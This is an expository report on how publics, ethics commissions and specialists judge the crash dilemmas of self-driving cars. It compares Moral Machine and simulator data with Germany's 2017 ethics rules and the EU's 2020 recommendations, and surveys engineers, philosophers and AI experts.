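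Participants in all 42 countries found the switch sacrifice most acceptable, the loop next and the footbridge least. The share of people who approved of each sacrifice varied substantially between countries. Although these dilemmas involved no cars, children or executives, the results resemble those of the Moral Machine, which also found a shared pattern that differed in strength between countries.

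*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* attributes the shared order to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. A norm invented in one region would be unlikely to produce the same order everywhere, but the 42 societies could have similar norms for similar reasons. Every society has reason to forbid killing people with one's bare hands, for example. The result is therefore good evidence that the order is widespread, but weaker evidence that basic cognitive processes explain it.

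The different levels of approval matter more in practice here than they do for the Moral Machine's preference for the young. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of trolley problems in a small horticultural community in Nicaragua, reports that about four-fifths of people in earlier samples approved of pulling the switch, but only about half approved of pushing the man. In a country 15 points below average on both, most people would still approve of pulling the switch, but most would disapprove of pushing the man. The study also found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several in the Nicaraguan community, a kind of population that large online surveys seldom reach.

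Awad and colleagues linked these levels mainly to relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Where it is low, people depend on the friends and partners they already have and are careful not to alienate them. People in such countries, especially Eastern ones, were more likely to reject the sacrifice. The proposed explanation is that refusing to sacrifice anyone signals to others that a person is less likely to abandon a friend for the greater good. This explanation has the same weakness as the other correlations between countries. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

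### Differences within countries

People disagree within countries as well as between them. The best recent estimate of how the two kinds of disagreement compare comes from *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, October 2026), and it concerns attitudes to AI in general. The report uses data from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutions put the same questions to people in many countries. About 42,000 adults in 29 countries answered. Each institution used generally accepted survey methods, so most respondents were unlike the self-selected audience of a website about moral dilemmas.

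This survey covered driverless cars, robot surgery and jobs, but not crash rules. On average, 57% of people said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them, and about 60% were worried that machines and AI would take over many human jobs.

Bautista and colleagues then divided the variation in the answers into two parts:

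share between countries = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries).

Differences between countries accounted for about 5 to 7% of the variation in answers, depending on the question. The rest was among people living in the same country. Nationality is therefore a weak predictor of whether someone would get into a driverless car.

Countries still differ considerably. The share of people worried about jobs ranged from about 43% in Finland to about 82% in the Philippines. This is compatible with only 6% of the variation in answers lying between countries, because individuals vary so much. Under the usual method for yes-or-no answers, that 6% and an average of 57% imply that about two-thirds of countries would lie between 46% and 68%. The difference between a worried minority and a worried two-thirds majority is big for a government, even though nationality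 is a poor predictor of what any individual thinks.

The 93% figure should not be applied to crash dilemmas, but the Moral Machine's estimates for age allow a rough comparison of disagreement within and between countries. If two answers are picked at random from American respondents, each to a dilemma about age, one will favour the young and the other the old about 38% of the time. With one American and one Chinese respondent, this rises only to about 42%. Part of the disagreement arises because the dilemmas differ in other ways, such as who is jaywalking, so the figures overstate how much people differ in their attitude to age. Still, they suggest that replacing a global rule with national ones would satisfy only a few more people on this question.

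People's comfort with self-driving cars is also separate from what they want the cars to do. Bautista and colleagues found that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery than people elsewhere. Japan also has the weakest preference for sparing the larger group, and neither result could have been predicted from the other.

A November 2026 poll is useful evidence of how warmly different publics will receive driverless cars, but it needs the same caution, because someone can be uneasy about such a car without having any view on whom it should hit. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found the British the most wary, with 73% uneasy. By then, robotaxis had begun to appear in London under licences granted in August. AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World* (2026) lists the other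 countries as France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States, and reports that Singapore stood out, with 43% of respondents positive about the technology.

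## Where do official ethics guidelines depart from public opinion?

While the Moral Machine was still collecting responses, a committee in Berlin was writing rules for the same kind of crash. Germany's transport minister had appointed the 14 members of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to develop ethical guidelines. They first met on 30 September 2016 and published 20 rules in June 2017.

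Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. The other members included professors of law, business ethics and technology assessment, a retired federal prosecutor, an auxiliary bishop, the heads of the national automobile club and the consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, led the working group on unavoidable harm. The members held five plenary meetings, questioned outside experts and went on test drives in experimental cars. They mention no public survey in their account of the procedure.

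### What the rules say about crashes

Most of the 20 rules concern other matters, such as liability, data and the handover between car and driver. Under Rule 5, designers should prevent dilemmas from arising, for example by improving the brakes or limiting the cars to traffic environments they can handle. Rules 7, 8 and 9 cover the crashes that still happen.

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, so a car must accept harm to either if that prevents injury to a person. The commission knew that a car following this rule might hit a road tanker to avoid a pedestrian and cause an oil spill, or damage the power grid and black out a city. It adopted the rule anyway because it thought a plausible rule that cars can follow now, and that prevents most accidents, was better than a more refined rule that they can't follow.

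In Rule 8, the commission says that a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the particular situation to be standardised, or to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. The argument relies on a distinction in German criminal law between breaking the law and deserving blame. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court that later considers her situation may find that she was not culpable. A programmer makes the decision years earlier and outside that situation, and the commission doubts that anyone could turn a court's retrospective judgement into general instructions.

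Rule 9 has four parts:

- In an unavoidable accident, a car may not distinguish between people by personal features. The rule names age, gender and physical or mental constitution.
- A car may not offset victims, which means trading some people's lives for the lives of others.
- "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."
- People who help to create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

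The ban on distinguishing people by personal features requires impartiality, but a car that ignores everyone's age still needs a decision rule for choosing where to go. The commission was reluctant to supply one, for reasons given in Rule 8.

### The hijacked aircraft

The commission's main legal precedent is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), which declared void a law that let the German armed forces shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Parliament had passed the law after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed without resisting arrest.

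Part of the judgment concerns the limits on using the military inside Germany, and the rest concerns the right to life and human dignity. The passengers and crew of a hijacked aircraft are helpless, and the court held that a state that shoots them down as a means of saving people on the ground treats them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation and so denies them the value that every human being has.

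The court also rejected several arguments against this conclusion. It called the idea that passengers consent to the risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". It dismissed the argument that they are doomed anyway, because the constitution protects a life no matter how short the time left, and because officials on the ground can seldom be sure that everyone on board will die. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means. If everyone on board is an attacker, shooting the plane down does not violate their dignity, because they are facing the consequences of their own choice and could turn back at any time.

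The commission cites this judgment for the principle that nobody may sacrifice innocent people for the benefit of others. It acknowledges that the principle is controversial in constitutional law and ethics, but says that lawmakers should follow it. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) says that the commission's rules largely reflect the court's positions on dignity, non-discrimination and equality before the law. Lütge was a member of the commission.

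The commission says much less about why cars should ignore personal features, but the judgment contains suitable reasons. The Federal Constitutional Court held that people have dignity regardless of their characteristics, physical or mental state, achievements, social status or life expectancy. The last point matters most for age, because the obvious argument for sparing a child over a pensioner is that the child has more years to lose. On the court's view, remaining years do not affect how much protection a life deserves.

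The commission also draws on dignity in what it says about the people inside the car. It holds that nobody may require car users to give up their lives for others, so their safety does not automatically come second. But car users may not sacrifice uninvolved people either. The commission describes a car on a hillside road that can avoid hitting several children playing there only by driving over the cliff. It asks whether a programmer should make this decision for the driver at all, and never says which way the car should go. The right choice would depend partly on whether children playing in the road count as uninvolved, which the rules do not settle.

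### Can a car reduce injuries without offsetting victims?

Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows programming that reduces the number of injuries. Programming a car to swerve into one person to avoid hitting five appears to be both forbidden and allowed under this rule.

The commission tries to separate the two by looking at when the decision is made. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in a crash. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest at that point, even that of the people a car later kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

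A simple calculation shows how much depends on the word "equally". Consider only crashes in which the car is heading for five people and could swerve into one instead, and suppose that anyone it hits will die. Let p be the chance that a particular road user, if she is caught up in such a crash, is the one standing alone. Her risk of dying is then

p, if the car saves the larger group
1 − p, if the car stays on course.

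For the average person, p, the chance of being the one alone, is 1/6, because one of the six people is alone. Saving the larger group cuts her risk from 5/6 to 1/6, so she has good reason to want it. But if she nearly always walks by herself, p might be 0.9, and saving the larger group raises her risk from 10% to 90%. People benefit equally only if p is the same for everyone, which is unlikely on real roads because a bus passenger will usually be in the larger group and a cyclist in the smaller one.

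However, the commission refuses to conclude from its own argument that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and says that it is wrong without exception for an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. It then allows that things may be different if several people are already in imminent danger and all that matters is to save as many as possible. In that case, it says, it seems reasonable to require the action that leads to the fewest deaths. The members could not fully agree on this point and asked for further research.

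Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that the explanation is inconsistent and that the aircraft is a poor model for road traffic. Shooting down an airliner means deliberately killing particular people who are almost certain to die. A car's software compares probabilities of avoiding harm, and road users all face broadly similar dangers, unlike airline passengers and the people in a stadium below them. As an example of several people already in danger, Kirchmair uses a case that the German jurist Josef Kohler published in 1915, in which a driver cannot stop and the people ahead, to the left and to the right cannot get away.

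Rule 9 can be read consistently to mean that a car may not turn danger towards somebody who was safe, that engineers may make improvements that lower the risk for everyone, and that the choice among people who are all already in danger remains open. But a pedestrian in the next lane is safe if the car stays on course and could be hit if it swerves, and the commission does not say which of these facts determines whether she counts as safe.

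Hilgendorf, who led the working group on these cases, seems to have had doubts himself. Kirchmair quotes him as suspecting that the law can give one life the same weight as infinitely many only while such decisions "remain textbook fictions". Germany's 2021 statute on self-driving cars included the ban on weighing people by personal features but no general ban on offsetting victims against one another.

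### The rules beside the Moral Machine

In their paper, Awad and colleagues compared their results with Rules 7 and 9. The table extends the comparison to the other preferences they measured. Its percentages are the shares of dilemmas in which visitors chose each option.

| Choice | German rules | Moral Machine visitors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Humans come first (Rule 7) | Spared humans about 80% of the time | Agreement |
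| More or fewer lives | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable (Rule 9) | Spared the larger group 75–80% of the time | Partly open |
| Young or old | No distinction (Rule 9) | Spared the younger group 74.5% of the time | Clash |
| Women or men | No distinction (Rule 9) | Spared women about 55% of the time | Clash with a weak preference |
| Higher or lower status | No distinction, though the rule does not name status (Rule 9) | Spared higher status 60–65% of the time | Clash with a weaker preference |
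| Involved or uninvolved | Uninvolved people may not be sacrificed (Rule 9) | Not tested directly; spared pedestrians over passengers about 55% of the time | Unclear |
| Legal crossers or jaywalkers | Not mentioned | Spared legal crossers about 65% of the time, less often in poorer countries | Varies by country |

Official guidelines depart from public opinion much more on age than on gender. A car that ignored both would spare each side about half the time, which is close to what visitors to the Moral Machine chose for gender but far from what they chose for age. However, visitors had to choose one side and had no option to treat young and old alike, so these figures cannot show how many people would object to a car that did.

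Awad and colleagues warn that governments that give children no special status will have to explain why, and will inevitably face a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices children. They are right about the explanation, but the backlash is a guess about how people will react to a particular accident, and surveys of imaginary crashes can't establish that it is inevitable. People might be just as angry if a car deliberately steered into an elderly woman.

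The public has a more definite view than the commission on whether to sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues conclude that software that does so would have strong public support even if no regulation required it. But in the Swedish survey, the average respondent was reluctant to let the car hit pedestrians even to save a larger group, and those pedestrians were in much the same position as the uninvolved people whom Rule 9 protects. The Swedish respondents and the commission therefore agree more than they appear to in the table.

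Rule 9 is hardest to apply to people who cross illegally. A jaywalker has helped to create the danger, so the rule might give her less protection than someone standing on the pavement. But she might also argue that her behaviour is a personal feature, which a car must ignore. Kriebitz and colleagues raise this problem about the 2021 statute, which doesn't define a personal characteristic, and they doubt that obeying the law on one occasion is comparable to age or ethnicity. Any answer would match public opinion better in some countries than in others, because visitors to the Moral Machine website from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers.

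### German drivers in a simulator

The Moral Machine collected clicks on pictures from visitors all over the world. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) instead compared the German rules with what people in Germany did when driving a simulated car. They tested 216 people at Osnabrück University, a city hall and a vehicle inspection centre, and analysed data from the 189 who completed the experiment properly.

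Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a car moving at a constant 36 km/h. Fog hid everything more than 55 metres ahead. When obstacles appeared in both lanes, the participant could not brake and had four seconds to change lanes or stay put. The computer took back control 15 metres before the collision, so nobody could aim for the gap, and the screen went black at five metres.

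In some trials one man stood in one lane and two, four or six men stood in the other. Participants hit the single man 95.4% of the time, whichever lane they had started in. Bergmann and colleagues consider this consistent with the commission's cautious approval of programming that reduces injuries. The agreement seems weaker than they suggest. The starting lane was random, so in roughly half of these trials a participant could save the group only by turning towards a man the car would otherwise have missed. Rule 9 forbids this kind of offsetting unless he counts as already in danger.

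The results on age contradict the rule more clearly. About 90% of participants saved a child over an adult, 91% saved a child over an elderly man, and 72% saved an adult over an elderly man. The figures for children are higher than the Moral Machine's 74.5%, but this does not mean that Germans care more about age, because age was the only difference between the two people in the simulator. The Moral Machine also varied who was jaywalking and who was in the car, and its average includes many comparisons between adults and the elderly.

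Another set of trials tested whether participants would protect uninvolved people. The car drove down a one-lane street towards a group of two to seven adults, and the only way to miss them was to mount the pavement and hit a single pedestrian. The commission would forbid this, but participants did it in about 85% of trials with a group of two and about 92% of trials with larger groups. Only 2.6% of participants never drove onto the pavement.

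The study by Bergmann and colleagues does not establish that Germans reject the principle. It gave participants no sign of whether the people in the road were careless or had a right to be there, and Bergmann and colleagues call for studies that make such recklessness explicit. The figures all stood still, participants had four seconds to choose, and counting the people was the easiest thing to do. The scene also put participants in the driver's seat, and people might expect something different from a car's manufacturer.

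On a mountain road, participants could save a group only by driving into a chasm. They did this in 52% of trials with two people ahead, 57% with three, 63% with four and about 70% with five to seven. Of the participants, 39% always sacrificed themselves, 20% never did, and 17% did so only when the group was large enough. The rest followed no clear pattern.

Bergmann and colleagues contrast this with the commission's text, which they read as forbidding cars from sacrificing their passengers. The text is a little weaker than that. It says that nobody may oblige car users to sacrifice themselves, and people can consistently admire a sacrifice without wanting to make it compulsory. The percentages are also the least reliable in the experiment, because participants risked nothing by driving off a virtual cliff.

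The participants had an average age of 24 and two-thirds were men, so the sample represents the German public no better than the Moral Machine's represents the world's. The experiment does show that people favour the young when they have only seconds to act, as they do when they can take their time over a cartoon. But as in the Moral Machine, participants had to hit somebody.

Bergmann and colleagues do not think the rules should simply follow these choices. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. They conclude that Germany has not reached this equilibrium on age, self-sacrifice and the pavement. The researchers want the authorities to explain the rules publicly, and to review them if people's attitudes do not change.

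In one of the smaller results, 62% of participants spared a kneeling man, whose head the car was more likely to strike, over a standing man. The chance of being badly hurt is not obviously a personal feature like gender, but it often goes with age, because old people are more fragile than young adults. The commission's ban does not resolve this, so even if a rule ignores age, regulators may still have to decide whether it should take fragility into account.

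### The European report and the distribution of risk

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) makes vulnerability central. The European Commission had asked the group behind it, 14 experts in ethics, law, philosophy and automated vehicles, for practical advice, and they worked on it from June 2019 to June 2020. Their chair, Jean-François Bonnefon, was one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, but the group recommended moving away from a narrow focus on crash choices, which it considered neither the only nor the most urgent ethical problem with these cars.

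The report has 20 recommendations. Its minimum requirement is that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, should face more danger from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. This applies to each new model and each software update, so a manufacturer cannot use a safe fleet to make up for one dangerous car. Cleaner air or less congestion cannot make up for extra injuries either.

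Recommendation 5 goes further and proposes using the cars to correct inequalities that already exist. It compares the harm that a group suffers with the time it spends on the road:

ratio = share of all deaths and injuries / share of all time spent on the road.

Suppose cyclists account for 4% of the time on the road and 12% of the harm. Their ratio of harm to time is 3, while people in cars, with perhaps 80% of the time and 60% of the harm, have a ratio of 0.75. Regulators could then require manufacturers to show how their cars will lower the cyclists' ratio, for example by slowing near bicycles or leaving them more room, even if that leaves less room for other road users. Bonnefon and colleagues would allow this only if the cars can recognise cyclists reliably, there is evidence that cyclists suffer more than their share of harm, and the total harm to any other group does not rise above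 its present level. They add that the policy would not mean valuing a cyclist's life above anyone else's, since it only corrects an imbalance that human drivers helped to create.

By the same reasoning, a car may take age into account, though not in the way the Moral Machine does. It may slow down and keep its distance near young children because they move unpredictably. It may do the same for wheelchair users, and the report also lists elderly people among the most vulnerable road users. People who want children to be safer would get some of what they want without any car choosing a child over a pensioner. Pensioners would be safer too, whereas Moral Machine visitors who had to pick between the two chose to spare the child.

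The German ban on personal features applies to unavoidable accidents, so extra caution in ordinary traffic does not break it. The two situations become harder to tell apart as a crash approaches, and Bonnefon and colleagues point out that there may be no exact moment when managing risk turns into a dilemma. Recommendation 6 treats dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management. Under Recommendation 6, a car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the report's principles throughout the events leading up to it and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. The group also doubts that a car can ethically or legally select a particular individual to hit.

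This is more practical than a list of imaginary crashes, but it still leaves the question of whether the number of people at risk should decide who is put in danger. Suppose a car minimises expected deaths. One path brings a 10% risk of death to each of five people, and another brings the same risk to one person. The expected deaths are 0.5 and 0.1, so the car takes the second path. If the risk on both paths rises to 100%, the figures become 5 and 1, and the car still takes the second path. It sacrifices one person for five even though its programmers never wrote a rule telling it to. A formula that gave more weight to protecting whoever is most exposed could give a different answer, and the report does not choose between the two formulas. Kirchmair also notes that the group declined to give a concrete solution for every dilemma and called for public involvement.

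The European experts also widened the idea of non-discrimination, which the German commission had applied to whom a car may hit. In Recommendation 11, Bonnefon and colleagues apply it to who gets to use the cars and on what terms, and ask companies not to create or reinforce large social inequalities between users.

Nobody yet knows whether the public agrees with this approach. Participants in the Moral Machine chose who should die, but they were never asked how much room a car should give a cyclist. The report calls for research into whether people would accept cars that behave differently around different road users.

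## What do specialists say when they are asked directly, and do they agree?

The German and European committees each had to agree on one text, but specialists who answer for themselves agree less. Researchers have mostly questioned people who build or regulate self-driving cars, so there is more evidence about engineers than about professional ethicists.

### Specialists and the public on the same questions

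Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison in *Driverless Futures?*. Between October 2021 and March 2022 they surveyed more than 4,600 people in the UK and about 1,800 in the US, and gave 80 specialists a shorter version of the same questionnaire. Of the specialists, 37 worked on the technology. The rest included social scientists, people who work on regulation and some who called themselves interested observers, so the group is loosely defined.

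| Position | Specialists | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the cars should come in only with support from a clear majority of the public | 12% | 76% | 70% |
| Agreed that the cars should stick to the formal rules of the road in all situations | 36% | 80% | 67% |
| Agreed that the cars may break those rules in some situations | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that a lack of human common sense would limit the cars | 31% | 60% | 53% |
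| Disagreed that human drivers and self-driving cars should use separate roads | 74% | 30% | 36% |
| Disagreed that technology companies should regulate the cars | 77% | 30% | 25% |

Two of these figures are uncertain, though the gaps are very wide however they are read. Tennant and colleagues give the UK figure for formal rules as 80% in their summary but 70% in their detailed results. They also attribute the 12% to "technological experts", which could mean all the specialists who answered (about nine people) or only those who work on the technology (about four).

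Specialists did not want the public to have a veto, but they were much less willing than the public to let the companies write the rules. Only 11% of them thought the companies should regulate the cars, compared with 51% of the US public. The wording may explain part of this difference, because the statement referred to "the technology companies that understand them", which gives respondents who know little about the subject a reason to agree.

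The disagreement over formal rules bears most directly on crashes. A car that always obeys the rules may not cross a solid line to avoid a child, even if the other lane is empty. The survey does not establish why specialists want exceptions. Tennant and colleagues suggest that specialists may find strict compliance too constraining, or may want cars to use judgement as human drivers do.

Specialists also tended to accept a lower safety standard than members of the public, who were most likely to say that the cars must be safer than the safest human driver. Yet only 46% of specialists agreed that there will always be some road casualties, compared with 69% of the US public. The specialists' two answers are consistent if even slightly safer cars save lives, because waiting for nearly perfect ones would then mean more deaths. Some specialists made roughly this argument in separate interviews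 with the same team.

The sample is a serious weakness. The researchers recruited people they knew of and members of two Reddit forums, and nearly 90% of those who took part were men. Of the 113 who started, 40 didn't finish the questions about the cars. Chance alone can't explain the gaps, since the margin of error on 36% would be about 11 points for a random sample of 73. Selection might explain some of them. For example, 71% of specialists said that the technology should definitely be developed, compared with 23% of the UK public and 29% of the US public. On this question, and on how comfortable they would feel around the cars, the specialists resembled the most technologically optimistic tenth of men in the public surveys. Their answers may reflect the enthusiasm that drew them to the field as much as what they learned there.

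### What would the people who build the cars have them do?

Unlike Tennant and colleagues, Milford and colleagues asked about crash dilemmas in the 46 interviews they report in *All things equal*. They recruited 24 of the participants in Switzerland and 22 internationally. Thirty-three had direct experience of developing self-driving cars, ten worked more generally in AI, automation or traffic control, and three were regulators.

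In the first dilemma, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers gave no details about either person and asked what the specialist would want to know before programming the car. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car. The car can hit the boulder and kill the passenger, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. Once a specialist had answered, the interviewer tried to change their mind, perhaps by adding people, changing someone's age or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

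| Response to the changes | Specialists |
|---|---|
| Kept their answer in both dilemmas | 13 |
| Changed their answer in both | 8 |
| Changed it only for the two pedestrians | 6 |
| Changed it only for the boulder | 2 |
| Wavered without committing to a new answer | 11 |
| Avoided the question | 6 |

One of the six who avoided the question suggested tossing a coin, and stopping the technology if this was needed more than very rarely.

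Seventeen specialists appealed to the number of lives, some to explain why they had changed their minds and others to explain why they hadn't. Their reasoning differed. One would save a thousand people over one and saw no strong reason to treat two against one differently. Another thought that a bus full of passengers might justify killing a pedestrian, but set the bar "pretty high". A third's reason for steering towards a lone pedestrian was that software can predict one person's movements better than a group's. One rejected counting lives altogether, because doctors may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save others.

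Ten specialists put the rules of the road first. Some of them said the car should never mount the pavement, even if several passengers died. Others would have it hit whichever pedestrian was on the wrong side of the road. A colleague disagreed, calling the very idea of jaywalking "one of the most unethical things" because it takes public space away from people.

Ten also mentioned responsibility, and eight of them would not let the car swerve away from the boulder however the interviewer changed the scenario. They argued that the passenger had accepted the risk of travelling by car and the pedestrian had not. One applied this even to children in the car, arguing that their parents had chosen to put them there.

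The boulder dilemma is almost the same as the falling-rock case in the Swedish survey, and the reason the eight specialists gave might also explain many of the Swedish answers. But percentages from the two studies cannot be compared, because the Swedes all chose from a fixed set of cases, while each specialist faced different follow-up questions.

Five specialists wanted to know whether the potential victims were good people or valuable to society. The German commission would not let a car consider either factor. Three specialists insisted on protecting the passenger. Age was not one of the five main themes Milford and colleagues identified, although the interviewers sometimes varied it and visitors to the Moral Machine cared about it a great deal.

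These counts shouldn't be read as votes, because nobody could change their mind about a jaywalker unless the interviewer brought one up. Milford and colleagues also say that their method cannot show whether specialists cared more about numbers or about rules. The interviews do show that many of the answers were unsettled. The work of these 46 specialists affects how real cars behave, but only 13 of them held to their first answer in both dilemmas.

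### Engineers who want someone else to decide

Many of the specialists were uneasy about having this influence. *Bearing the weight* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2024) reports on the 24 Swiss interviews, held between March 2022 and February 2023. When asked whether their own moral framework would be a suitable guide for programming a car to handle collisions, eight participants said no, four were unsure and two said yes, one of them replying "Yeah, why not". The rest gave no clear answer.

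Among those who doubted themselves, one worried about personal bias, and another admitted to being too aggressive and fond of risk to be a good model for a car. A programmer would refuse to code a dilemma without clear guidance. Only one of the 24 described having worked out the basis of their ethics in a structured way, while 11 traced their sense of right and wrong to their upbringing. Even so, 12 thought that programmers and designers like themselves would bear some moral responsibility for what the cars did.

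Seventeen wanted an ethical framework. The German commission had published its rules about five years earlier, but they did not bind anyone in Switzerland. Fourteen thought a mix of people should write the framework, such as engineers, officials, academics and members of the public, and eight mentioned ethicists or philosophers. The specialists disagreed about its legal form. Six favoured government regulation and another six a mixture of government rules and industry standards. One feared companies would use a law to attack their competitors, but also thought self-regulators tend to be weak.

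The specialists' modesty doesn't mean they would make poor decisions, and someone who answers "why not" may be less careful than someone who has doubts. Milford and colleagues conclude that people who develop the cars need ethical training. How much this would help depends on how training affects people's judgement, and the best evidence comes from people who have had the most ethical training.

### Do philosophers judge differently?

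Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. One was the switch version of the trolley problem, though none was about self-driving cars. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 63% of the 1,736 who responded favoured switching and 13% were against it. Most of the others were undecided, found the question too unclear or thought it had no correct answer.

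Among philosophers who took a side, the share in favour was

63.4 / (63.4 + 13.3) = 83%.

That is close to the share of lay people, about four-fifths, who approved of pulling the switch in earlier studies. The comparison is rough because the philosophers said what one ought to do, while lay participants usually say whether an action is acceptable. But it gives no sign that philosophers as a group see this case very differently from lay people.

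Philosophers agree about the switch much more than they agree about moral theory. The Canadian magazine Maclean's published results from an earlier survey of 931 philosophers, in which 635 favoured switching. Only 220 leaned towards consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes and includes utilitarianism. Another 241 leaned towards deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, and 169 towards virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. Even if every consequentialist favoured switching, they would make up only about a third of those who did. Supporters of rival theories can therefore often accept the same action, which is encouraging for anyone writing rules for cars.

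A philosopher's answer to a trolley problem may still not predict his or her answers to other moral questions. *No Correlation Between Ethical Judgment in Trolley Dilemmas and Vaccine Scenarios* describes an earlier study in which people who sit on ethics committees or work for them considered three trolley cases and three imaginary trials of a vaccine that might harm the volunteers. In general they were willing to sacrifice one person to save five, and unusually willing to push a man off a footbridge to do it, but they were reluctant to call the vaccine trials justifiable. Their answers to one set of cases did not predict their answers to the other. A self-driving car crash has some features of both, since engineers write the car's rules in advance, as researchers do for a trial, but the victims die at once, as in the trolley cases.

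Training in ethics also fails to remove at least one ordinary bias. People's verdicts on trolley cases can depend on the order in which they read them. Someone who has just refused to push the man may be less willing to pull the switch. In an experiment with several versions of the problem, order influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced other academics. This weakens the case for giving special trust to a trained ethicist's first reaction to a crash dilemma.

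Training may still be useful. An ethicist may be better than an engineer at noticing that a rule treats two similar cases differently, or at working out what else the rule implies. Experts' judgments may also be steadier in other respects. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* examined how stable people's verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas are but did not include professional philosophers.

No published study appears to have given professional ethicists and members of the public the same crash dilemmas involving self-driving cars. *Goodness behind a wheel* comes fairly close. In it, scholars who had published in a bioethics journal judged traffic scenes, which some read as descriptions and others watched as video clips. But the stakes were low, and nobody had to choose a victim. Without a direct comparison, nobody can say by how many points ethicists and the public differ on sparing a child.

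### Specialists in AI more generally

Surveys about AI as a whole, which are larger, also find that specialists and the public have different priorities. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to pick the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. After removing inattentive respondents, they had 516 people from a sample that matched the US census and 140 who work on AI.

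Safety was among the top five values for 76% of the public, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. The AI workers picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. They also rated most values as less important when the researchers described a particular system, such as one that predicts disease or recommends films. But the two groups agreed on some conflicts between values, and both would put safety ahead of transparency and people's autonomy.

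Some of these differences come from who works in AI. Among the AI workers, 52% described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public sample, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the difference over fairness. Specialist opinion might therefore shift if different people joined the field, even if nobody learned anything new about AI.

A German survey comes closer to machine moral decisions. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI specialists, most of them also in Germany. The journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, came out in 2026, but Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, dates the data to early 2023, soon after the release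 of ChatGPT.

Participants rated statements about what AI will do within ten years, and the researchers converted the ratings to scales from −100 to +100. Each cell below gives the specialists' average first and the public's second.

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Personal risk | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
| acts according to moral concepts | 11 / −32 | 6 / 34 | 46 / −14 |
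| decides about our death | −38 / −33 | 24 / 51 | −58 / −51 |

The public thought self-driving cars were even more likely than specialists did, but saw much more risk in them and hardly any net value. The two groups disagreed more about AI acting according to moral concepts. Specialists thought this fairly likely and clearly good, while the public doubted it would happen and rated the prospect slightly negative. Some people may have been put off because they weren't told whose moral concepts the AI would follow.

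Both groups strongly disliked the idea of AI deciding about human death. That matters for surveys of crash dilemmas, where respondents say whom a machine should kill without first saying whether they want it to make such a choice. The statement they rated is vague, though, and may have made people think of weapons or hospitals. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 specialists rated each one. With so few specialists, the 7-point gap on death could easily be due to chance, but the 46-point gap on the value of self-driving cars is too big for that.

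Brauner and colleagues also argue that specialists weigh risks differently from the public. When they compared individuals, perceived benefit had about 3.2 times as much influence as perceived risk on specialists' overall judgements, and about twice as much on the public's. But when they compared the 71 statements, the ratios were about 1.6 for specialists and 1.4 for the public. The evidence that specialists see less risk is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they care less about the risks they see. The two groups also ranked the statements similarly, with a correlation of 0.86 between their value ratings.

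A larger American survey found a similar pattern. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, describes a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI specialists. The specialists were more optimistic in nearly every area, by about 30 percentage points on jobs, but neither group was optimistic about areas that depend on trust and social cohesion.

### How far does "the expert view" exist?

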